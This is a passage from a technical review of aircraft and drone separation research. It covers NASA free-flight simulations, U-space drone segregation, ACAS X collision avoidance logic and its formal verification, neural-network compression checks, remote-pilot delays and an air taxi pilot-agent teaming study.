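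The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes. The ratings were highest when they managed every aircraft, and stayed fairly flat across the three mixed conditions even as Amarillo's peak traffic rose from 26 to 44. The number of instructions they issued followed the same pattern. But in an earlier simulation, where controllers remained responsible for separating the free-flying aircraft, their workload was highest when those aircraft were most numerous. The transfer of responsibility therefore seems to reduce workload more than the crews' freedom or the cockpit software does.

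Some of the extra capacity came from new planning tools and from sending routes to aircraft as data instead of reading them out, rather than from free flight. With these, a single controller handled peaks of 21 to 26 managed aircraft in the high-altitude sectors, well above the usual threshold. No condition had 40 managed aircraft in a sector, so the experiment cannot show how many more a controller could have handled with the tools alone.

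The controllers ranked the condition in which they managed all the aircraft as the safest and the one with the most self-separating traffic as the least safe. Lee and colleagues attributed much of this to the growing number of late conflicts, which was largely a product of the simulation. Late conflicts involving aircraft flown by staff and software rose from 13 to 71 as traffic increased, while those involving the airline pilots hardly changed (15, 19 and 17). The rise in losses of separation from three to seven is weak evidence either way. It could easily be due to chance, each loss had its own circumstances, and losses between two managed aircraft did not increase.

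Another of the controllers' objections would apply even if every crew performed perfectly. Self-separating aircraft save the controller work only if the controller can largely ignore them. But a controller who ignores them is unlikely to notice a conflict the software has missed, and knows little about the aircraft when an alert appears. The controllers thought it was too late to start making critical decisions with only two or three minutes left. They often could not tell whether the crew was already responding to the conflict, or whether the response was correct.

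The rules also left the controllers' authority unclear. In the last three minutes before a loss of separation, the 2004 controllers fell between two levels in the scheme of Sakakeeny and colleagues, one where they could intervene freely and one where they could intervene only if invited. They had an alert on the screen but no duty to act on it. Lee and colleagues concluded that designers should either make the cockpit and ground systems compatible enough for pilots and controllers to share these conflicts, or reconsider showing them to controllers at all. Both options seem better than an alert that leaves controllers unsure whether to act. The Überlingen collision showed the danger of a controller intervening without knowing what the crews' software has told them.

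### Separation from the air or from the ground

In March 2010 the same two centres compared self-separation with the main alternative, automated separation from the ground. Every aircraft in the Langley experiment separated itself, while software on the ground separated every aircraft in the Ames experiment. Both experiments used the same airspace above 29,000 feet over the US Midwest, with the same aircraft in the same starting positions. Traffic was 1.5 or 2 times the density the researchers took to be the current maximum, 18 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles.

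At Ames, the ground software checked for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. It sent new routes directly to the aircraft without the controller's approval if the change stayed within set limits, including 2,200 feet of altitude, 60 degrees of heading and, for aircraft without a set arrival time, 90 seconds of delay. Larger changes went to the controller for review. If a conflict remained two minutes before the predicted loss of separation, another program automatically ordered one or both aircraft to turn, and the controller could not stop it. At Langley, the pilots used the cockpit software, and controllers played no part in separation.

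The two arrangements differ on both of the axes that Sakakeeny and colleagues use. Control was centralised at Ames and distributed at Langley. At Ames a person stepped in mainly when the software prompted them, whereas at Langley a person approved every change of route. Any difference in the results could therefore come from where decisions were made or from how far they were automated, and the experiments cannot separate these explanations.

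Ten controllers took part at Ames, in two groups that each staffed four sectors and a supervisor's position. They had ten hours of hands-on training. At Langley, 48 pilots took part in groups of 12 after five hours of hands-on training, and the researchers later excluded two who lacked recent flying experience. Computers flew the several hundred other aircraft in each Langley run. The main runs lasted 30 minutes and varied the density of traffic and whether arriving aircraft had to meet a schedule. Shorter runs tested what happened when arrival times changed, either for one aircraft after another or for all at once.

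Wing and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two designs in performance or in acceptability to participants, where they considered the results comparable. On average, both systems detected and resolved conflicts more than five minutes before the predicted loss of separation. Pilots gave their workload a mean of 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 10 in the main runs, and controllers rated mental demand at 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 7. These scales measure different things, so the means don't show which group had the easier job. Controllers' ratings were significantly higher at twice today's traffic than at 1.5 times, but pilots' ratings were not. This is to be expected, since a controller handles the problems of a whole sector and a pilot only those of one aircraft.

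Among flights matched between the experiments, six losses of separation occurred in the airborne experiment and none in the ground-based one, an apparent exception to this general similarity. Other aircraft in the ground-based experiment did lose separation, however. The 192 matched ground-based flights lasted half an hour each, for a total of at most 96 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, 96 hours without a loss show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about one in 32 hours.

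The Langley pilots had ten losses of separation, including those outside the matched area. Wing and colleagues attributed five to faults in the software or the simulation, four to a combination of such faults and pilot error, and one to a pilot who became overloaded and descended against procedure. In four of the ten cases, the program that flew the background traffic had broadcast a wrong target altitude. The cockpit software relied on that altitude and predicted no conflict until the aircraft were almost too close, which left the pilot between zero and 20 seconds to respond.

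The researchers planned to correct these faults, and it would be unfair to count them all against self-separation. But real aircraft can also broadcast wrong data, and a design in which each crew relies on what other aircraft transmit must be able to handle errors. The false altitudes were an unplanned test of this, and they revealed more about the design's weak points than another set of fault-free runs would have.

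At Ames the hardest cases arose where departures from St. Louis climbed into dense traffic. A climbing aircraft's flight computer does not hold it to a fixed vertical profile, so software predicts its path poorly, and many of these conflicts were detected with less than four minutes left. Controllers often wanted to stop the climb until the other aircraft had passed. Under time pressure they usually gave the order without checking the new altitude for conflicts. Meanwhile the emergency program might turn the same aircraft off its planned route, making the controller reconsider an altitude that might already have been unsafe. Sometimes two or three such conflicts appeared at once.

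Neither the controller nor the program was necessarily wrong. One was changing the aircraft's altitude and the other its heading, each without allowing for the other's next step. The pilots could follow both instructions, to turn and to level off, whereas the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen had to choose between contradictory orders. But the combination sometimes led to a loss of separation. The researchers left out an override only for the experiment and intended the proposed design to give controllers a way to stop the program. An override would help only if the controller noticed in time that the program was about to act.

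The participants' judgements also suggest that traffic density was the main difficulty. Controllers called the operation safe after 91 percent of the main runs at 1.5 times current traffic, but after only 68 percent at twice current traffic. With so few controllers, that difference was not statistically significant. Pilots reported that safety had been compromised at some point in 11 percent of their main runs, and two thirds of those reports came from runs in the denser traffic.

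Neither experiment was designed to include equipment failures, moving storms or errors in the wind forecast. Scripted failures would have made the tests harder, but researchers can script only the failures they have thought of, and participants who have just finished their training expect something to happen. The Langley pilots came in on their days off, and each flew alone, without a second pilot to check the chosen manoeuvre. They may therefore perform worse than a full crew, but they may also react faster when the software fails than a crew that has seen it work for years.

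### What became of free flight

In *For Spacious Skies*, Wing and Cotton proposed "autonomous flight rules" as a third set of rules alongside the visual and instrument ones. Pilots flying under them would take responsibility for separation and share the airspace with traffic following the existing rules.

European research projects on self-separation moved towards less crowded airspace. NLR's *Self Separation and Highly Automated ATM*, which describes a project intended to reverse this trend, calls it remarkable because the inventors of self-separation had meant it for crowded skies. The shift is understandable given what happened in NASA's densest scenarios, but it also removes the main benefit of self-separation, because controllers are not the bottleneck where there are few aircraft.

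US rules have required ADS-B transmitters in most busy airspace since 2020, but they do not require aircraft to broadcast their planned turns and altitude changes, which NASA's cockpit software used to predict conflicts. Controllers still keep airliners apart at cruising altitude.

NASA researchers, Wing among them, have since revived the idea as "digital flight". Operators would keep their own aircraft separated from others, in cloud as well as in clear air, by sharing their intentions digitally and letting automation resolve conflicts. The proposal covers drones and air taxis as well as conventional aircraft, and it no longer requires a person in the cockpit. In 2004, the controllers had warned that procedures at the time included spare distance to absorb mistakes, and that a large increase in traffic could use it up. The plan in NASA's 2025 studies to start with generous distances and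 reduce them as evidence accumulates also addresses this concern.

### Separate regions in Europe's U-space

For drones, European law relies largely on segregation. Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, allows a country to designate U-space airspace, where drone operators must use certified digital services. U-space is the European counterpart of UTM. Before a flight, the service provider checks that the planned route does not overlap in space and time with one it has already authorised. During the flight, it gives the operator information about other traffic and airspace limits.

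Where U-space lies inside controlled airspace, such as the zone around an airport, drones must stay segregated from aircraft that receive a controller's services. A fixed boundary would waste space on quiet days or obstruct traffic on busy ones, so the rules allow for "dynamic airspace reconfiguration". When crewed traffic needs more room, the air traffic control unit temporarily reduces the area open to drones by changing its lateral or vertical limits. It notifies the service providers, which must update or withdraw any flight authorisations that conflict with the new limits. Once the crewed traffic has passed, the controller can reopen the space to drones.

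Europe segregates crewed aircraft from drones in controlled airspace, where a controller can move the boundary between them. Outside controlled airspace, where there is no controller to do this, crewed aircraft may fly through U-space alongside drones, but they must make their position electronically visible to the service providers.

A boundary also has no effect on a drone whose operator ignores the system. Reported drone sightings have recently forced airspace near major European airports to close, and reconfiguring the airspace would not have made those drones leave.

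### A tower controller's tools for moving the boundary

In the Delft dissertation *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Janisch (2026) designed and tested a display for tower controllers to supervise automated drone traffic. The work starts from the expectation that controllers will not be able to manage the details of drone missions, so automated UTM has to direct the drones. If UTM did so in the same airspace as the controller's aircraft, a person and a program would be managing different traffic side by side. The concept avoids this by giving the controller and UTM separate areas and putting the controller in charge of temporary changes to the boundary between them.

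The controller's basic tool is the geofence, a digital boundary, readable by UTM software, that closes an area to drones. The display also shows where the drones intend to go and what limits their choice of route. A drone cannot always take the obvious detour. For example, it may lack permission to fly over a crowded district, so closing one area may send it somewhere the controller did not expect.

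Air traffic controllers took part in three simulations, and Janisch improved the display between them. The controllers had to keep arriving and departing aircraft moving while avoiding conflicts with drones. The experiments recorded which tools and strategies the controllers used and assessed the effects on safety and efficiency.

In the first simulation, controllers could direct drones only with geofences, which proved insufficient. Controllers could close an area but could not tell the UTM system how to route drones around it, and the resulting routes were hard to predict.

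For the second simulation, Janisch added commands that let controllers tell individual drones to take another route, circle or land. Most controllers then adopted what Janisch calls an active strategy, steering single drones around crewed aircraft much as they would steer an aeroplane. Others closed larger areas and left UTM to manage the drones, a passive strategy that made the drones take more detours. Controllers preferred the passive strategy when they were busy.

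The third simulation added a tool that highlighted predicted conflicts, and controllers could now close several areas at once. The tool helped them see conflicts, but they could not always resolve them, and several losses of separation followed. Controllers who used the active strategy struggled most.

A rough calculation suggests why late action fails. Suppose a controller closes an area two kilometres wide while a drone is in the middle. At 15 metres per second, the drone needs about 67 seconds to leave. A medical helicopter flying at 120 knots covers just over four kilometres in that time. The controller must therefore close the area while the helicopter is still more than four kilometres from its edge, even if the UTM system and the drone respond at once. Commanding a single drone can be quicker, but the controller then has to work out each encounter separately, which segregation was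 supposed to make unnecessary.

Janisch found that the passive strategy appeared to be the safest overall and that the active one worked best as a last resort. The controllers chose their own strategies, so some of the difference may come from the controllers themselves or the situations they faced. They preferred the passive strategy at busy times, which makes it less likely that it looked safer only because they used it when little was happening. The experiments were exploratory and too small to estimate how often separation would fail at a real airport, but several losses of separation among professional controllers are enough to show that the concept was not ready.

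The U-space regulation gives controllers the power to move the boundary, but in the first simulation this was not enough by itself. It seems to work when controllers close a generous area early, and to work poorly as a response to a conflict that is already developing. Controllers have time to act early for scheduled arrivals, but often not for medical helicopters and other unscheduled flights.

Janisch therefore recommends permanent segregation along the standard routes of crewed aircraft, so that controllers need to move the boundary less often. For other flights, the drones' reactions should be easier to predict, with clear rules on how they behave near crewed aircraft and a display that shows what the UTM system is about to do.

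Another proposal is to put a second person in charge of the boundary, because combining tower control with drone supervision raised concerns about human performance. The proposal is worth taking seriously because one controller in the Washington tower was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes on the night of the collision. It would also add a handover, since a tower controller who heard from an approaching helicopter would have to contact the second person, who would then have to close the area in time for the drones to leave.

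## Collision avoidance software that coordinates between aircraft, and what has been proved about it

Airliners depend on TCAS II in the last minute before a possible collision, when there is no time to move an airspace boundary. Its engineers wrote its logic as a large set of if-then rules. Changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small corrections need extensive analysis. In the early 2010s the FAA began to support a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), for which a computer works out the best advisory for each situation in advance.

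The result is a table of numbers that researchers can check entry by entry. They found errors when they checked an early version this way, and also found errors in the neural networks that others proposed as a compact substitute for the table.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which represents a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. The model consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the costs. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything relevant about the past.

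The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) lists five state variables in the model for vertical advisories: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. The model treats the other aircraft's accelerations and the pilot's response delay as random. It assigns a very large penalty to a collision, and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, since pilots who receive many needless alerts stop trusting the system.

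The best action is the one with the lowest expected total cost, which the Bellman equation defines:

V(s) = min over a of Q(s, a), with Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards. The table stores Q for every combination of state and action.

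In an invented encounter, the software has two decisions left, and at each it can advise "climb" or give no advisory. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. At the second decision, the aircraft will either be passing clear of each other, which carries no penalty, or still be converging. If they are still converging, giving no advisory leads to a collision 30 percent of the time, for an expected penalty of 300. Advising a climb reduces the risk to 4 percent, for an expected penalty of 10 + 40 = 50. Climbing is the better choice, so V for that state is 50.

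The calculation then moves back to the first decision. Climbing immediately leaves a risk of 0.2 percent and has a penalty of 10 + 2 = 12. If the software waits, the aircraft have a 20 percent chance of still converging at the second decision, so the penalty for waiting is 0.2 × 50 = 10. The software therefore waits. If that chance were 30 percent, the penalty for waiting would be 15, and the software would tell the pilot to climb at once.

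The real calculation works backwards in the same way, from the moment of closest approach through a grid of states. Some results look odd at first. The table gives no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending can prevent it. It also delays an advisory when the aircraft are at nearly the same height, because it will be clearer a moment later which one will end up above the other.

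In flight, the software looks up the costs for the current state and interpolates between the nearest grid points. Because its sensors are imperfect, it keeps a set of weighted possible states, uses the weights to average the costs of each action, and selects the action with the lowest average. It adds further costs during the lookup, for instance to prevent "descend" advisories near the ground.

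The advisories are optimal only for the costs and probabilities that the designers chose. In the example, halving the cost of an advisory to 5 would give climbing at once a lower cost than waiting, 7 rather than 9. The designers of ACAS X spent 15 months repeatedly simulating the logic and adjusting it. They also flew 279 scripted encounters with Xa, the version for airliners, and then tested it for nine months on ordinary flights, which led to further changes.

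### Versions for airliners and drones

ACAS Xa issues the same vertical advisories as TCAS II, and the FAA has published the technical order that manufacturers need to build it. ACAS Xu is for large uncrewed aircraft, many of which climb too slowly to escape by a vertical manoeuvre alone, so it also advises turns. ACAS sXu does the same for small drones. Developers are working on ACAS Xr for helicopters.

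The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE have published a joint standard for Xu, and RTCA has published one for sXu. These standards specify how to build the systems but do not require anyone to carry them. Memory is an obstacle for Xu. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put Xu's horizontal table at more than 2 gigabytes after the designers had reduced it by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of working memory.

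Small drones in the United States mostly use simpler systems. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Most of these operators detect other aircraft by receiving their ADS-B broadcasts. The FAA generally does not let small drones broadcast ADS-B, partly because so many transmitters could overload the frequencies. A drone can therefore move out of a helicopter's way, but the two cannot coordinate their manoeuvres. The FAA wants a new technology for two-way communication, but GAO criticised the agency for setting no technical milestones for it.

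### How two aircraft choose compatible directions

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both aircraft use it to coordinate and both crews respond.

ACAS X uses the same explicit messages as TCAS, and the choice made by the aircraft with the lower transponder address takes priority. If that aircraft sends a message ruling out a climb, the second aircraft's software adds a very large penalty to every climbing advisory and chooses among the rest.

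Turns are more complicated to coordinate than climbs and descents. Two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination is less obvious. The designers of Xu therefore calculated a second table from another Markov decision process, in which the actions are the messages. The leading aircraft looks up its turn in the first table and its message in the second.

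Implicit coordination needs no message. Both aircraft apply the same rule to the same positions and velocities, and mathematicians prove beforehand that the resulting manoeuvres fit together. Researchers at NASA's Langley centre, among them César Muñoz, developed rules of this kind and proved them correct with a theorem prover. The idea is easiest to follow for turns. Let s be the first aircraft's position minus the second's, and v the first aircraft's velocity minus the second's, both seen from above. Each aircraft calculates

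d = s_x v_y − s_y v_x

For the second aircraft, s and v both have the opposite sign, but the two minus signs cancel, so both aircraft get the same d. Dividing the size of d by the relative speed gives the distance at which they will pass. Each aircraft then turns to whichever side moves d further from zero, and the effects of the two turns add up.

For example, one aircraft flies east at 200 metres per second, and another flies west at the same speed, 10 kilometres ahead and 500 metres to the north. If neither turns, they will pass 500 metres apart in 25 seconds. Under the rule both turn right, the first towards the south and the second towards the north. If each moves sideways at 20 metres per second, they pass about 1,500 metres apart. If both moved south at that speed instead, they would still pass 500 metres apart.

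To choose between climbing and descending, each aircraft calculates how far above or below the other it will be at their closest point. The two results have opposite signs, so one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If the result is exactly zero, a fixed rule has to break the tie.

Explicit coordination fails if the message does not arrive, and implicit coordination fails if the aircraft run different software or work from different data. In a nearly perfect head-on encounter, a small measurement error can change the sign of d for one aircraft, so that the two turns cancel out. It seems sensible to exchange messages where a link exists and to fall back on a common rule where it does not. Both methods still depend on each aircraft carrying out its part, and the Tupolev over Überlingen did not do so.

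### Proving which advisories are safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues set out to prove when an ACAS X advisory prevents a near collision, which the system's designers define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The ACAS X table was too large to verify directly, so the researchers first worked out the positions from which each advisory is safe, and then compared these with the table.

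For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they assumed that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or harder until reaching that rate. The gentlest climb that satisfies this gives the lowest path the aircraft can take. Any other aircraft that stays far enough below this path is safe. If the other aircraft is at distance r and relative height h, and the two close at speed r_v, the condition is that for every future time t

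|r − r_v t| > 500 feet, or h < h_n(t) − 100 feet

where h_n(t) is the height of the lowest path. For an aircraft in level flight, the climb takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. Against an airliner approaching head-on at the same height, with a closing speed of 900 knots, the pilot must therefore begin at least 1.5 nautical miles away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the advisory has to come at 2.7 nautical miles.

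The team proved these regions correct in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The theorem covers a whole sequence of advisories and any pilot who stays within the assumed limits, including one who climbs harder than asked or accelerates the wrong way before responding. It also assumes that the other aircraft's vertical speed and the relative horizontal velocity between the two aircraft stay constant.

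They then checked the table from run 13, a development version of ACAS X, at all 648 billion combinations of values it contained. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and a different advisory would have met it.

The team first required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, and found about 15 billion counterexamples. The designers considered many of these to be false alarms, because ACAS X is designed to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it later if necessary. The team then relaxed the condition to also accept any advisory that a later one could still correct. The table below shows the results for a steady pilot, who hardly accelerates before responding, and an erratic one, who may accelerate in either direction at up to half the acceleration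 of gravity.

| Seconds before the pilot follows the first and second advisories | Counterexamples, steady pilot | Counterexamples, erratic pilot | No provably safe advisory, steady pilot | No provably safe advisory, erratic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 266 million | 399 million | 11.0 billion | 11.0 billion |
| 1 and 2 | 100 million | 164 million | 11.3 billion | 11.7 billion |
| 3 and 5 | 39 million | 669 million | 11.5 billion | 12.9 billion |
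| 5 and 7 | 32 million | 899 million | 11.6 billion | 14.2 billion |

For the steady pilot, counterexamples become rarer as the delay grows, but only because more states have no provably safe advisory at all and no longer count as counterexamples, so the decline does not mean that slow pilots are safer.

In the most instructive case from the first comparison, an aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that was 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both continued, the first would pass well above the second. The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would level off in the path of the descending aircraft, and a near collision would follow unless a later advisory corrected the first. The ACAS X designers had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and were already correcting it.

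The counterexamples do not measure how often ACAS X would fail, because the grid includes many situations that hardly ever occur and the conditions are stricter than necessary, so some of the rejected advisories are safe. However, the comparison covered only the grid points and assumed perfect sensors. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It was useful mainly because the designers could turn the counterexamples into test cases for the complete system.

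Later work has relaxed the assumptions of the original proof and reduced the labour involved. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the other aircraft as an opponent in a game, free to change course. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that generates the formula for the safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the proof of the same theorem from one formulation of the safe region to another. This is useful because the formulation that is easiest to prove is too slow to check against billions of table entries.

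### Neural networks in place of the table

Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the Xu table using less memory. An early prototype used 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Together they needed less than 3 megabytes. But a network also produces an output for every input between the table's grid points, where nobody has specified the correct output, and 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot cover all of those inputs.

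In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a program that can prove statements about all the inputs in a region at once. Each of the 45 networks has 300 nodes that calculate max(0, x), so they pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we knew which of the two each node did, the network would reduce to linear equations that a standard method called simplex can solve, but 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

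Reluplex avoids trying them all. It searches for an input that violates the desired property, at first letting some nodes break the max(0, x) rule. It then repairs these nodes one by one and splits the problem into two cases only when repeated repairs of the same node fail. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to determine the rest. If the search finds no violating input, the property holds for the entire region.

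The team tested ten properties. Six held on every network they were tested on, including two stating that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft straight ahead. A seventh held on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on an eighth property, about strong turns. The remaining two failed. One failed on 35 networks because they tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away, which the team later judged acceptable. The other failure was a real discrepancy between a network and the table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining.

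Reluplex, which produced these proofs, rounds numbers as it calculates. It monitors the accumulated error, but this does not guarantee that rounding never affects a result.

The ten properties have since become a standard test for such programs. In 2017, proving the first property on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) gives the competing programs 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property. Researchers have also begun to ask how likely a violation is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates a property, for a given distribution of inputs. When a property is already known to fail, these bounds are more informative than another counterexample.

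### From single advisories to whole encounters

A network can satisfy all ten properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because each property concerns a single advisory. Safety depends on a closed loop, in which the aircraft turns in response to an advisory, the turn changes the network's input, and the network issues a new advisory one second later.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed this loop for the same 45 networks. To make the task as easy as possible for the software, the analysis assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight ahead at constant speed.

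They worked backwards from the near collisions. They divided all situations with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other into about 1.27 million groups, by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the network would have issued the advisory that leads there. It repeated this step until no earlier situation was possible, or until it reached a starting point outside the system's range of 10 nautical miles. In the second case, it had found a route from a normal start to a near collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the network's inputs, for example to the nearest 500 feet.

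The program usually found such a route in less than a minute. The near collisions still occurred when the routes were replayed on the original networks, without rounding. In one, a slow drone begins to turn as soon as a fast aircraft comes within range, but cannot get out of the way in time. A longer range might solve this. In another, more worrying case, the drone is already moving away from the path of an aircraft approaching from behind, and the network turns it back into that path.

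Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When the height difference was changing, the average was only 0.07 per batch, or about one in every 21 million encounters. The random tests also found failures only in a narrower range of speeds.

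The version with rounded inputs has been proved never to have a near collision in one restricted case, when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots). Few drones fly that fast, and the proof does not apply to the original networks. However, a manufacturer could install the rounding step along with the network, so that the aircraft uses the version covered by the proof.

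The networks were an early prototype, so the result does not show that the standardised Xu is unsafe. Many of the failures also involve an uncommon combination of a slow drone and a very fast aircraft. But the study reveals a weakness in the usual measure of success, the ratio of near collisions with the system to those without it. A system that causes some collisions can still score well if it prevents far more.

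Two newer approaches try to make the networks safe by construction. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the logic behind KeYmaera X to connect a proof about the vehicle's motion with a check of the network that controls it. If the network outputs only actions that the proof allows, the vehicle is safe for unlimited time.

Christensen and colleagues instead keep the table entries that the network gets wrong, which they find by comparing the network with the full table at every grid point. In flight, the software checks these stored entries before it uses the network. Their networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and the combination matched the table at every grid point. The combination needed almost a thousand times less space than the table for turns, and more than ten times less than the table for climbs and descents.

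However, they used simplified, openly available tables, and the tables for the full standards are up to four orders of magnitude larger. Their check also doesn't cover inputs between the grid points. Most importantly, a perfect copy reproduces the table's mistakes, so their method would have preserved the "do not climb" error from run 13 if it had still been in the table. A convincing case for a compressed system therefore needs separate arguments that the table is safe and that the network agrees with it.

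### The five-second pilot and the delayed link

TCAS calculates its advisories for a pilot who responds after exactly five seconds. The KeYmaera proofs allow up to five seconds for a first advisory and three for a strengthened one. In the ACAS X model the delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding in each second. If that chance is one in five, the average delay is five seconds, but the probability of no response after ten seconds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

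The random delay is an improvement because the table then takes late responses into account, but it still poorly describes a pilot who has decided to do something else. The Tupolev's crew were following the controller, so they did not have a one-in-five chance of obeying in each second. Other researchers, working on an air taxi, have tried to include the operator's decisions in the proof itself.

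The communication link also delays a remote pilot's response. Suppose a drone that can climb at only 500 feet per minute receives an advisory 35 seconds before the closest approach. If the pilot responds in five seconds, the drone climbs about 245 feet in the time left. A further ten seconds of link delay reduces this to about 160 feet, little more than the 100 feet that defines a near collision. The drone could carry out the manoeuvre itself, but the remote pilot may have information that its software lacks, such as an instruction from a controller.

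Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, designed software that calculates how long a drone can safely wait for its pilot in each encounter. Sakakeeny and colleagues had left open the point at which relying on a remote pilot stops being safe. The software uses another Markov decision process with only two actions, waiting and evading. Its solution is a map of waiting times that range from 1 to 40 seconds and mostly lie between 5 and 10. They are shorter when the aircraft meet head-on than when one overtakes the other.

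Without a command from its pilot, the drone stays on course as long as the map allows at least four more seconds and the software predicts no loss of safe distance. Otherwise the onboard detect and avoid system takes over. When a late command arrives, the drone carries it out if the software finds that it is still safe. If it isn't, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot wanted, perhaps a sharper left turn. If there is none, it tries the opposite direction in the same plane, and finally accepts any safe manoeuvre.

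The simulations covered 10,000 encounters of four minutes each, with link delays that averaged about five seconds. The new software reduced the number of times the onboard system took control because no pilot command was available from 87,153 to 10,278, and the drone received about 16 percent more pilot commands. When a late command was unsafe, the software found a safe manoeuvre in the pilot's chosen direction in 84 percent of cases on average. No near collision occurred in any configuration, which by the 3/n rule puts the risk below about 3 in 10,000 encounters of this kind.

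The effect on smaller losses of distance is less clear. They occurred in fewer encounters, but the aircraft were too close for slightly more of the total time, about 0.019 percent compared with 0.016 percent. Tabassum and Bai divide these shares of time by the total number of simulated hours, report the results as a probability per flight hour, and classify the risk as "remote" on an FAA scale. The classification means little, because simulating twice as many encounters would halve the reported risk without making anything safer.

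The pilots were also simulated, with a statistical model supplying their reactions and NASA's detect and avoid software choosing their manoeuvres. These simulated pilots had no information that software could not also have had, so the experiment could not test the main reason for waiting for a human, who may know things the software does not. The drone's average deviation from its route was practically the same with and without the new software, at about 1,690 metres. The simulations are reasonable evidence that a drone can often wait a few seconds for its pilot without much added risk. Testing whether the pilot's answer is worth waiting for would take an experiment with real pilots, and with controllers giving them instructions that the drone cannot hear.

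## Formal verification of an air taxi flown by a person and an autonomous agent

The proofs about ACAS X treat the pilot as a delay followed by a manoeuvre. An air taxi with a software copilot needs a fuller description of the pilot, who also accepts or rejects what the software proposes, and each acts on the other's response. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, led a NASA-funded project to put the pilot and the software into one mathematical model. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the case study.

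The aircraft is an AW609, a tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. The researchers flew it only in a flight simulator, X-Plane. A pilot on board is in command, and the copilot is an agent, a program that monitors the flight and selects its own actions. The agent is a set of if-then rules written in Soar, a programming framework modelled on human reasoning.

### Two emergencies

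In the first scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The aircraft can also get its position from a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's accelerations. The agent treats a sensor as reliable if the position it gives is close enough to that given by at least one other sensor. When GPS fails this test, the agent warns the pilot that GPS is unreliable and gives a position calculated from the other two sensors. The pilot then accepts or rejects the warning.

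In the second scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the pilot sees it first. The pilot calls off the landing, which opens a checklist. The agent reminds the pilot of the GPS fault, works out routes to other landing sites, presents the best one and explains the choice. The pilot accepts that route or asks for alternatives and picks one.

The requirements for both scenarios come from crew resource management, which trains airline pilots to share information and decisions as a crew. The designers gave the agent two basic skills from this training. A crew member who passes on information waits for the other person to acknowledge it, and the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision. If a sensor is faulty, the agent must therefore report the fault, wait for the pilot's answer and act on it.

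One of the resulting safety requirements is that the agent must keep using the current sensor if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. This protects the pilot's authority but does not ensure that the aircraft's position estimate is accurate. A pilot who wrongly trusts the GPS will keep flying by it, and the aircraft will still meet the requirement.

### Contracts between the pilot and the agent

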